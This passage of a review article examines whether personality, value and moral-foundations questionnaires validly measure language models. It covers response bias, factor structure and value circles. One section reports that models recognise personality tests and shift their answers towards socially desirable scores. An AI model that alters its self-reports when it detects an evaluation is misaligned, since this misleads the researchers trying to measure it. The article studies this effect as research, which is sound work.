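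The new questionnaires may have done well because the researchers kept items that formed clear groups in GPT-4o mini's answers. Such items are likely to have closely related meanings, so people will probably group them in the same way. Cipriani and colleagues similarly suggest that the model interprets items in a more standardised way than people do. Simulated answers are therefore useful for finding badly worded items, even if the model captures little of how people differ.

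In the study of digital technology, each simulated person had the same age and gender as a real one, so the researchers could compare their scores directly. Simulated and real scores on the same skill correlated at only .20 to .34. Each of the six simulated scores, including those for communication and safety, correlated at least as strongly with the real people's problem-solving scores as with their scores on any other skill. The simulation seems to have captured a general relation between demographics and confidence with technology rather than each person's particular strengths.

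Petrov and colleagues had much less success with demographic profiles, but they asked each item in a separate conversation. Cipriani and colleagues put the whole questionnaire in one prompt, which lets a model keep related answers consistent. Differences between the questionnaires and models could also explain some of the gap.

### Why simulated people produce clearer factors

When a model simulates people, the researcher supplies the differences between them, and the model only has to turn those differences into suitable answers. When models answer for themselves, any differences in their traits come from their design and training, and those traits may not vary independently of one another.

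A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose one item measures agreeableness, another measures conscientiousness, and each has a standardised loading of .8. If their errors are independent, then

correlation between items = .8 × .8 × correlation between traits

Two items for the same trait correlate at .64 in both people and models. If two traits correlate at .20 in people, items for different traits correlate at .13, and factor analysis can easily separate the traits. If the traits correlate at .92 across models, items for different traits correlate at .59. This is so close to .64 that the traits will be hard to separate, and factor analysis may find only one.

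The loadings in this example are the same for people and models. Measurement invariance allows traits to correlate more strongly in one group than in another, so the merged traits in Zierahn and colleagues' data don't prove that the items measure something different in models. But the data would look much the same if the items measured only one thing in models, such as a preference for desirable answers.

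The contrast between simulated people and models answering for themselves has exceptions. The 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues also simulated people, and their answers did not reproduce the human structure, though the descriptions of these people contained little about personality. Simulated answers about climate change did not reproduce the human structure either.

To find out why traits merge across models, researchers could train some versions of one model to be more agreeable but not more conscientious, and others to be more conscientious but not more agreeable. All the versions would take the questionnaire without a persona, and observers would check that their behaviour differed as intended. If the items separated into two factors, the traits probably merged in existing models because developers tend to train for both at once. If the behaviour differed but the items still formed one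 factor, the questionnaire would be failing to measure traits the models had.

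## Whether scores reflect traits or response bias

A language model can answer consistently because of a response bias rather than a trait. A response bias is a tendency to answer in one direction regardless of the item's content. One sign of it is agreeing with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted".

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Sühr and colleagues found an early sign of response bias in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without personas, and the models often agreed with both an item and its opposite. After reverse-scoring the reverse-keyed items as usual, the researchers calculated

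agree bias = average score on forward-keyed items − average score on reverse-keyed items

A consistent respondent gets similar scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so their agree bias is close to 0. A program that always answers 5 scores 5 on the forward-keyed items and 1 on the reverse-keyed ones, so its agree bias is 4.

The average bias was about 0 among 1,015,342 people who took the questionnaire online. The bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Fewer than 0.5% of people had a bias as extreme as 1.5. GPT-4's bias was larger than 89% of people's, which is high but not statistically significant.

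However, models don't always lean towards agreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then as yes-or-no questions about one of them. In English, all five models accepted that option less often in the yes-or-no versions. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concludes that the models favoured the word "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, but they seem instead to have rejected more statements in the yes-or-no format, even when rejecting them meant saying "yes". Llama 3.1 8B originally chose the first option 2,915 times out of 3,394. When Braun asked whether it disagreed with that option, it should have answered "no" 2,915 times to be consistent, but it did so only 1,390 times.

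### Giving desirable answers

A respondent may also choose answers that make a good impression. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* (Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this tendency, called social desirability, from acquiescence, a preference for the "agree" side of the scale whatever the item says. Reverse-keyed items can't expose social desirability, because someone who wants to look kind will agree with "I sympathise with other people's feelings" and disagree with "I am not interested in other people's problems", just as a kind person would.

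In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested for social desirability bias by giving models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with each batch in a new conversation. The table shows GPT-4's scores.

| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
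|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every score moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. The other models shifted the same way, though Llama 2 did so only slightly. Salecha and colleagues think models change their answers when they detect a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test also shifted its answers to single items, about as much as presenting five items together did.

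Acquiescence can explain only part of the shift. GPT-4's scores moved by 0.76 points on average with all items worded in the forward direction, and by 0.37 with all items reversed. If a growing tendency to agree raised the first figure and lowered the second by the same amount, their average, about 0.57 points, estimates the effect of desirability alone. The estimate is rough because the reversed items contained negations that GPT-4 may have misread.

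Another possibility is that models tend to choose middle answers when given an item without context. GPT-4's single-item scores were mostly close to 3, the middle of the scale. O'Malley (2026) considers this explanation for a similar result in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*. Four older OpenAI models answered health questionnaires as a random member of the public. GPT-4o mini scored 17.5 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire when given one item at a time, but 5.6 when given all nine together. Scores moved significantly in the desirable direction in 14 of 16 comparisons.

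The single-item answers about anxiety and depression were near or slightly above the middle of the scale, so a preference for middle answers could explain some of the shift. This fits the alcohol answers less well, because all four models scored well below the middle of that scale, between 2.5 and 13.1 out of 40.

### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, provide a way to estimate trait and bias separately. They describe each answer as

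x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

Here x is the answer, m is the middle of the scale and θ is the respondent's trait level. The bias, b, is positive for a respondent who leans towards high numbers and negative for one who leans towards low numbers. The keying, k, is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, m is 3. Over many items the errors roughly cancel out, so a respondent's average raw answers, before reverse-scoring, are

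forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 6 − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Solving the two equations gives

θ = 3 + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

b = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model's forward mean is 4.0 and its reverse mean is 3.6. Its trait level is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, and its bias is 7.6/2 − 3 = 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.0. One who used only the reverse-keyed items would reverse-score 3.6 and report 2.4. The same model would look clearly extraverted on one test and somewhat introverted on the other. (The agree bias that Sühr and colleagues measured is twice b, or 1.6 in this example.)

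The same two averages show whether respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. If trait and bias are independent, then across respondents

covariance of the two means = variance of b − variance of θ

because differences in bias make the two means rise and fall together, and differences in trait make one rise as the other falls. With enough items, each mean has a variance close to the variance of b plus the variance of θ. The correlation between the means, ρ, is therefore

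ρ = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)

Rearranging this gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = variance of b / (variance of b + variance of θ) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in trait, and a correlation of 1 means that they differ only in bias.

### Results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied this method to 56 instruction-tuned models, treating each model as one respondent. Of these, 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The models answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO without personas, one item per conversation. The human data came from 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire. The table shows the correlation between the forward and reverse means.

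| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | .73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | .64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | .81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | .61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | .68 |

For neuroticism, the bias share was (1 − .82)/2, or 9%, in people and (1 + .68)/2, or 84%, in models. Across the five traits, it was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models.

Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them reduced the models' correlations only slightly, to between .55 and .74. The correlations changed by at most .08 when the researchers used only reverse-keyed items without negations, so difficulty with negation wasn't the cause either.

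Some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that the bias comes from training models to be agreeable, which should push them all the same way. A model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, so it doesn't seem to be a single general tendency.

This method counts social desirability as part of the trait, because desirable answers move the two means in opposite directions. The 10% to 19% of variation attributed to traits may therefore include differences in how strongly training pushed each model towards desirable answers.

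### How bias makes a test look reliable

Meyer and colleagues then extended the analysis to 29 instruments, each measuring one trait or one aspect of a trait. Five were the IPIP-NEO scales, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk, some with questionnaires and some with tasks such as choosing between two lotteries. A lottery task can also have forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, if option B is riskier in some problems and option A in others. Researchers can then distinguish a tendency to choose the riskier option, which produces a mix of As and Bs, from a tendency to answer B.

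For models, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items appeared less consistent, with a correlation of −.95. In people, the correlation was only −.41. When all or nearly all the items were forward-keyed, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, and alpha was between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −.52 on one behavioural task.

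A small example shows why. Suppose an item's total variance is 1, made up of 0.1 from the trait, 0.5 from bias and 0.4 from error. After reverse-scoring, the correlations between items are

same keying: 0.1 + 0.5 = .6

opposite keying: 0.1 − 0.5 = −.4

A test with ten forward-keyed items has an alpha of .94, which most researchers would consider excellent. With the same respondents, reverse-keying five of the items lowers the average correlation between items to .04 and alpha to .32.

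We would expect the correlation of −.95 if models differ mostly in bias, so it isn't entirely separate evidence. But it does show that the problem extends to risk questionnaires and behavioural tasks. The pattern also appeared in all ten versions of the procedure, which included showing models the earlier items, reversing the order of the options and reading the probability of each option.

Response bias could account for the negative alphas of the base model PaLM 62B in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, because the questionnaire they used, the IPIP-NEO, is nearly balanced. But bias alone can't produce the high alphas that instruction-tuned models had on the same questionnaire. Those models answered as different personas, so the content of their answers really did differ.

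### Larger and more capable models

Among the 46 open-weight models, larger models were only slightly less biased. The correlations between size and the amount of bias ranged from −.14 to −.25, and none of the five was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

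Meyer and colleagues also measured average bias across 14 instruments that had both kinds of item. It was .48 for open-weight models, .23 for proprietary models and .09 for the average person. The human figure may understate people's bias, because the researchers averaged many people's answers before calculating it, so biases in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

The bias share of 81% to 90% mostly describes smaller open-weight models, since half of the models had no more than about 7.5 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models also had positive, though weaker, correlations between the forward and reverse means. But ten models are too few to estimate a correlation well. An observed correlation of .50, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.19 to .86, and a negative correlation would mean that these models differ more in trait than in bias.

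### Models that share a trait

A large bias share doesn't show that any one model lacks a disposition. Suppose every model had an agreeableness of 4.2 and they differed only in bias. Every model would be agreeable, even though the trait variance would be 0 and the bias share 100%.

Psychologists have had the same problem when testing people. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) discusses tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in blue. Nearly everyone shows the effect, so experiments replicate it easily. But people differ little in the size of the effect, so the test is bad at ranking them. Its statistical reliability is therefore low, even though the effect is real in each person.

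Some evidence suggests that models share a profile. Zierahn and colleagues found that scores differed little between models, and Pellert and colleagues described the profiles of six English-language models as "surprisingly homogeneous". *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average BFI openness scores between 4.58 and 4.69 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, compared with 3.98 for people. Their neuroticism scores were between 1.96 and 2.11, compared with 3.04 for people. A general tendency to agree can't explain both results, because most of the BFI's neuroticism items are forward-keyed, so agreeing with everything would have raised those scores too.

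In Meyer and colleagues' data, however, most models had trait estimates close to 3, which is evidence against a strong shared profile in that sample. One reason may be that the models saw only one item at a time, since GPT-4's scores in Salecha and colleagues' study were also close to 3 under that condition. The method also can't distinguish a moderate trait from answers that ignore the items' content. A model that answers 4 to every item gets a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1, and so does a moderately extraverted model that leans towards high numbers.

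In their abstract, Meyer and colleagues describe the profiles as products of the test, "not properties of the models themselves". This claim is stronger than their analysis of differences between models can support. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they warn against concluding too soon that models have no dispositions.

The word-rating study by Kriegmair and Wulff, which shares an author with this one, is also a reason for caution. The models it tested differed in stable ways that response bias couldn't explain.

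### Other explanations for the same pattern

The quantity b includes anything that moves answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the same direction, and some of that may depend on the items' content. For example, the IPIP-NEO's neuroticism items include "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A model that denies having feelings might disagree with both, and a model that answers as a typical person might agree with both to some extent. The method would count this as a difference in response bias, although the models differ in how they interpret questions about themselves. The same could happen with items that assume a body or a social life.

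This could explain why the bias goes in both directions on personality questionnaires. It is less likely to explain the bias in the lottery tasks, where a model can choose between options A and B without claiming any feelings. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether the bias shrinks on items adapted for models.

Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which can exaggerate a small preference. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 40%, "neutral" 35% and "disagree" 25%, it will always answer "agree", even though its probability-weighted average is only 3.15. But the researchers also found the link between reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency when they used the probabilities, so the temperature setting probably didn't create it. Salecha and colleagues likewise found social desirability bias at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

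The results also describe only default assistants. The researchers reasonably argue that a model's default behaviour matters most for how people use it. But default assistants may differ less in their traits than the characters the same models can play, and greater trait variance lowers the bias share. If the variance of b is 0.4 and the trait variance is 0.1, the bias share is 80%. If personas raise the trait variance to 4, the bias share falls to 9%, although the bias is unchanged.

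### Reducing bias in the test

Balanced questionnaires remove much of the distortion from a model's total score. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, then under Meyer and colleagues' model

score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

Of the 60 neuroticism items in the IPIP-NEO, 27 are reverse-keyed, so p is .45. A bias of 0.8 would raise the score by 0.08 points, compared with 0.8 on a test with only forward-keyed items. Total scores from this questionnaire are therefore much less vulnerable to directional bias than scores from one-sided tests.

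Balancing the items doesn't remove bias from the individual answers, however. In *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, which studied human respondents, each scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so acquiescence cancels out in the total scores. But the factor model fitted the items much better once the researchers added a latent variable for acquiescence. Factor analyses of models' answers may need the same correction. Bias could also help explain why, in Peereboom and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to a HEXACO test produced a factor consisting almost entirely of reverse-keyed items.

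Social desirability requires a different solution. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) had models compare pairs of statements that described different traits but were roughly equally desirable. Choosing one over the other does little to make a model look better, so its choice should depend more on the traits. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as 50 personas with known Big Five levels. They took the test once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression.

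When the models rated statements one at a time, the second instruction shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, the shift was significant in only four. Scores from the pairs still mostly followed the personas' assigned traits, though less closely than the ratings did. The comparison put the pairs at a disadvantage because the 60 statements produced only 30 answers as pairs but 60 as ratings.

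The models were explicitly told to impress, so the experiment doesn't show how much they distort their answers without that instruction. Pairing statements can also introduce a new bias if a model tends to favour the one on the left or right, so researchers need to balance which trait appears on each side.

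## Whether human value structures hold in language models

Values allow a more demanding test of construct equivalence than the Big Five, because Schwartz's theory predicts how each of its ten values relates to every other. The theory arranges the values in a circle, and the further apart two values are, the lower their correlation should be. The Big Five traits are only weakly related in people, so they give a model no detailed pattern to match. On Schwartz's circle, benevolence and universalism (together called self-transcendence) lie opposite power and achievement (self-enhancement). Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) lie opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

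Ten values can be arranged in a circle in 181,440 different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, so a model is very unlikely to reproduce the predicted order by chance. The test also doesn't depend on average scores, so a model's answers could still form the circle even if it scored much lower on power than people do.

### Drawing and comparing circles

Researchers look for the circle with multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of correlations into a map. Each value becomes a point, and the method places highly correlated values close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. One common way to convert a correlation, r, into a distance is

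distance = √(2 − 2r)

If there were only four values, each with a correlation of 0 with its two neighbours and −1 with its opposite, the distances would be 1.41 between neighbours and 2 between opposites. On a flat map, only a square has these distances, and its corners lie on a circle. Real correlations rarely fit a flat map exactly, so the method finds the arrangement that fits them best.

A map of this kind has no natural top or left side. Before comparing a model's map with the human one, researchers use Procrustes analysis to shift, rotate and if necessary flip one map until its points are as close as possible to the matching points on the other. They can then add up the squared distances that remain, where 0 means that the maps are identical. Alternatively, they can compare the two maps one axis at a time with Tucker's phi:

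phi = sum of (x × y) / √(sum of x² × sum of y²)

Here x and y are the positions of the same value on the two maps. As when comparing factors, .85 is the usual minimum for fair similarity.

### An early test on generated text

Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, looked for Schwartz's circle of values in generated text instead of questionnaire answers. They told GPT-3.5 to "elaborate on" questionnaire items, value definitions or value names, then counted how often the responses used words from a dictionary of 1,068 value-related terms, where "danger", for instance, counted towards security. When the prompt was a questionnaire item, the responses always contained more words for the intended value than for any other.

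The circle was much less clear. The overall similarity to the theoretical map was .92 or .93, but on one of the two axes it was only .41 to .53. Universalism appeared near security and conformity, and self-direction and hedonism had swapped places.

The overall figures are less impressive than they look. Fischer and colleagues seem to have calculated them from the distances between values, which are always positive, so even unrelated maps score high. If the labels on a perfect circle of ten values were randomly shuffled, the distances would still match the original ones at about .89 on average.

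This study varied only the topic of the prompt, so it could show that GPT-3.5 stays on topic but not which values occur together in the same respondent.

### Telling a model which value to prioritise

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire that divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones, with three items for each. Each item describes a person, for example "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents rate their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. Six models answered the whole questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. The human map came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

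The table shows the sum of squared differences from the human map, so lower numbers mean a closer match. The GPT-4 and Gemini Pro columns are for a temperature of 0, and the last column covers all six models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

| Prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | .92 | .87 | .42–.92 |
| Names | A title and surname | .32 | .71 | .12–.71 |
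| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | .53 | .42 | .15–.75 |
| Persona | A short description written by the model | .25 | .39 | .22–.58 |
| Value anchor | One value to prioritise | .23 | .11 | .10–.23 |

With the basic prompt, models tended either to give almost the same answers every time or to answer inconsistently about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. The inconsistent answers support this conclusion, but the near-identical ones don't, because a model with fixed values would also repeat its answers.

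The models matched people much better on average scores than on the maps. Most combinations of model and prompt ranked the values roughly as people do, with benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. Gemini Pro's ranking with the names prompt correlated at about .84 with the human ranking, even though its map was a poor match (.71). A model can therefore rank values much as people do even when its answers don't show which values conflict.

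The value anchor prompt produced the best match in nearly every case. It told the model to answer as a person who prioritises one thing, such as "obeying all rules and laws". These descriptions came from a different questionnaire on the same values. The models gave high scores to the named value and its neighbours on the circle, and low scores to values on the opposite side. In most of the models, the scores around the circle roughly followed a sine wave.

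This pattern is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose each value's position is an angle, and a respondent told to prioritise the value at angle a scores the value at angle t as

score = cos(t − a)

The score is 1 for the prioritised value, 0 for one a quarter of the way round and −1 for the opposite value. If the prioritised values are evenly spaced, the correlation across respondents between the values at angles t and u is

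correlation = cos(t − u)

With ten values, neighbours are 36 degrees apart and correlate at .81, while opposites correlate at −1. Putting these correlations into the distance formula gives exactly the distances between points on a circle. A model can therefore pass the test just by judging how compatible other values are with the one in the prompt.

That ability is not trivial, because the prompt mentions one value and the model has to work out the other 18. But the researchers assigned each simulated respondent a value to prioritise, and they took those values from Schwartz's theory. Ye and colleagues' study of values in models' advice had the same problem, since most of its prompts also named values from the theory.

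### A circle from the questionnaire's wording

Researchers can recover much of the circle without having a model answer the items. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, gave the same 57 items to models that only produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Items with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

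Raw embeddings rarely correlate negatively, because all the items share general features of English sentences. The circle depends on negative correlations, so Pellert and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each item's embedding. This makes some negative correlations unavoidable, but it doesn't determine which values will be opposites.

In the best of five models, the correlations between the 19 values explained 55% of the variance in the human correlations. Tucker's phi was .88 on one axis of the map and .82 on the other. Items measuring the same value were also slightly more internally consistent than in people, with an average alpha of .77 versus .70. The models may have seen the questionnaire during training, but they were not told to reconstruct the theory.

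Because the embeddings describe sentences rather than anyone's priorities, a circle in a language model's answers is weak evidence of values unless it matches the human circle more closely than the wording alone would predict. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for personality questionnaires, and their best model did much better than a method based on similarity in meaning. Rozen and colleagues did not compare their results with such a method.

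### Value directions inside a model

Geng and colleagues found that trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were organised much as traits are in people's ratings. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did a similar analysis for values, mainly in the same model. They also asked whether a model represents a value the same way when it expresses that value spontaneously as when it is prompted to.

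They collected 26,334 messages that people had sent to chatbots and had the model answer them in two conditions, one with no instructions about values and one with a prompt to prioritise a value such as stimulation. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers found a direction for each value by comparing the average activations for responses that did and did not express it, much as Geng and colleagues had done for traits.

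This gave each value an "intrinsic" direction, from responses without value instructions, and a "prompted" one. The two partly overlapped. The researchers separated what they had in common from how they differed, which in the simple case of two directions of equal length amounts to

shared axis = intrinsic direction + prompted direction

difference axis = intrinsic direction − prompted direction

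Two components explained 72.5% of the variance across the ten shared axes, compared with about 22% if the axes had been unrelated. The resulting map resembled Schwartz's circle, with an R² of roughly .6 to .7 for the positions of the four broad groups of values. The match for all ten values was also better than chance.

The difference axes did not form a circle. Han and colleagues found that prompting for each of the ten values tended to move the model's activations in a similar direction, which they link to general instruction-following. A shift that is similar for power and benevolence can't place them on opposite sides of a circle.

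Adding a value's intrinsic direction to the model's activations also raised the model's score for that value on English questionnaires by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale. Adding the prompted direction raised it by 2.44. After the researchers removed the overlap between the two directions, the effects fell to 0.23 and 1.31, so most of the intrinsic direction's effect depended on what it shared with the prompted one.

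This is better evidence than the embeddings that the human organisation of values affects a model's output. But "intrinsic" is a strong word for these directions, because they only separate responses that express a value from responses that don't, and a request for career advice may bring up achievement whatever the model's priorities are. Qwen could have the same ten directions whether its usual advice favoured achievement or tradition. GPT-4o mini's judgements may also have contributed to the circle. If it often labelled the same responses as expressing both benevolence and universalism, the directions for those values would be similar.

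### Items from real requests

Questionnaire items about values are easy to recognise. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses less obvious items, based on 104 real requests to chatbots, Reddit users and an advice columnist. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each request, and 681 people rated how similar responses were to their own thoughts. They also completed a standard value questionnaire. A response counted as a measure of benevolence, for example, if people who scored higher on benevolence tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts.

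This method avoids relying on what a response appears to be about. In samples from two existing collections of texts labelled with values, the labels matched the values of the people who identified with the texts in only 5% and 10% of cases.

The new labels contain errors too. Each response had only about 46 raters, so if none of the responses were related to any value, roughly 110 of the 5,200 possible pairs would reach the required correlation of .30 by chance. The final set has 286 such pairs.

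Han and colleagues had 44 models rate the responses in the same way. Most models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over power, achievement and tradition. People also give both security and self-direction fairly high average scores, even though the two are on opposite sides of the circle. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts only that respondents who value one unusually highly will tend to value the other less.

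Results from a prompting experiment fit the theory less well. Prompting GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence raised its benevolence score by only 0.11 points but its security score by 1.08, even though security isn't next to benevolence on the theory's circle of values. Prompts for several other values, including universalism and power, worked as expected. The relations between values in a model's responses may therefore be less orderly in realistic situations than on a questionnaire.

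Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used the same items without asking models to rate anything. They gave each request to eight open-weight models and measured how likely each model was to write each of the five responses. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which value an item measured.

| Scores | Variation explained by value | Expected by chance |
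|---|---|---|
| Models' answers to a 40-item questionnaire | 53% | 23% |
| Probability of models writing the responses | 4% | 4% |
| People's ratings of the same responses | 8% | 2% |

The models' questionnaire answers grouped by value, but the probabilities did not. The figure for people was low, probably partly because of label errors, but clearly above chance. The labels therefore contain some information about values that is missing from the models' probabilities.

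The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models because Song and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, which gave longer responses lower scores. This adds variation that is unrelated to values and isn't present in people's ratings. Correcting for length didn't remove the gap between the models' value rankings in the two tests, but it might have made some grouping by value visible.

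The models could usually tell which value a questionnaire item measured but could rarely tell which value a response reflected. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire to make the values less obvious, the share of variation explained by value fell from 53% to 43%. That drop was not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive evidence that the models answered consistently because they recognised the values.

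### Two clusters of moral foundations

Moral foundations theory predicts two clusters instead of a circle. The individualising foundations, care and fairness, concern how individuals are treated. The binding foundations, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity), concern group cohesion. In a sample of 1,282 Norwegians, care and fairness correlated at .61, and the binding foundations correlated with each other at .64 to .67. Correlations between the two clusters were only .08 to .37.

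In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested for these clusters across 21 models from six companies. The models rated how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, such as a student copying a classmate's answers or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Earlier researchers had given the same scenarios to a nationally representative sample of Americans.

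As in humans, models that judged disloyalty more harshly also tended to judge disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity more harshly. But care and fairness, which are correlated in humans, were not strongly correlated in the models, and care correlated strongly with authority and sanctity. Kirgis suggests this is because all the companies train their models to avoid toxic output, whatever other values they have. Some models may also judge every kind of violation more harshly than others do, but that would have strengthened the correlation between care and fairness too.

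Correlations across 21 models, many from the same company, are imprecise. The result still matters because no persona or value prompt created the differences between models. On average, most models also judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than Americans do, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. Larger and more capable models were usually further from the human average.

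*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared six open-weight models with the Norwegian sample on a 30-item questionnaire. Two control items checked whether the models were responding to the content of the questions, and three models failed. Those models' average scores looked close to human ones only because their answers were flat or near the middle of the scale. Qwen3-8B passed the check 99% of the time with the usual answer scale but only about 30% of the time when the scale was reversed.

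Gemma 4 scored higher on both individualising foundations than on any binding one, as Norwegians do on average, though its gap was about twice as large. The two larger Qwen models did not show this order, because they scored unusually high on purity. These are comparisons of averages, and Andersen and Dichas acknowledge that they couldn't test correlations between foundations, because they asked each item in a new conversation and had only one set of scores for each model.

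Their steering experiments provide little evidence about the clusters, because the steering seems mostly to have disrupted the model's answers. Adding a loyalty direction to Gemma's activations raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36. It also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9, as would be expected if the binding foundations were connected. But adding an individualising direction raised all three binding scores by about as much and lowered care.

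### Changing the language

We would expect a model with one set of moral priorities to make similar judgements in different languages. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in six languages. They used a dictionary of moral words to measure how strongly each dilemma involved each moral foundation, then tested which foundations predicted whether the models judged an action permissible.

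In English, Russian and Chinese, the moral foundations divided into the two expected clusters. Language about care and fairness made a judgement of "permissible" more likely, and language about loyalty, authority and sanctity made it less likely. The other languages did not show these clusters. In Hindi, loyalty made a "permissible" judgement more likely while sanctity made it less likely, and in Spanish, fairness and authority had the opposite effects from those in English. These patterns only partly matched findings from the corresponding human cultures.

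Some of the differences may come from the researchers' translation of the dictionary and many of the dilemmas. Care did not significantly predict the models' judgements in any of the six languages when the dilemmas were originally written in that language. Andersen and Dichas cite a study by Meltem Aksoy in which models' scores on a newer moral foundations questionnaire also varied across eight languages. Bilingual people sometimes make different moral judgements in different languages too, so a fair comparison would include them.

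Psychologists also disagree about whether moral foundations questionnaires measure the same constructs across human cultures. Some studies have found the same five factors in Western and non-Western samples, while others have found that the five-factor model fits poorly in many countries. If a model's answers in Hindi don't have the same structure as Americans' answers in English, the difference may come from the questionnaire rather than the model. Schwartz's values provide a more reliable human standard, since their circular structure has appeared in samples from many countries.

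### Holding values and knowing how they relate

The circles found so far are mainly evidence that models have learned how people's values relate. The closest matches appeared when a prompt told the model what to prioritise, and a fairly close one appeared in embeddings of the questionnaire's wording, which involved no respondent. The match was much worse with the basic prompt, which supplied no priorities. The shared axes in Qwen show that this learned structure can influence a model's output, but not that the model consistently favours some values over others.

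Part of the circular structure of human values may also come from the meaning of the words, as D'Andrade and Shweder argued about personality ratings. But Schwartz's theory explains the circle by conflicts between motives. A person usually can't pursue excitement and safety with the same action, so someone who values both highly has to keep giving up one for the other. Rozen and colleagues note that such conflicts can cause people stress and gradually make their values more coherent. A model that recommends a risky career to one user and a safe one to another doesn't face the consequences of either choice.

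Models' answers would be better evidence of held values if the models were assigned no priorities and had to trade one value off against another. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a questionnaire format called a Q-sort, in which people and models rank the same statements under the same constraints. Respondents cannot rate everything as important, but a model could still rank the statements using its knowledge of people.

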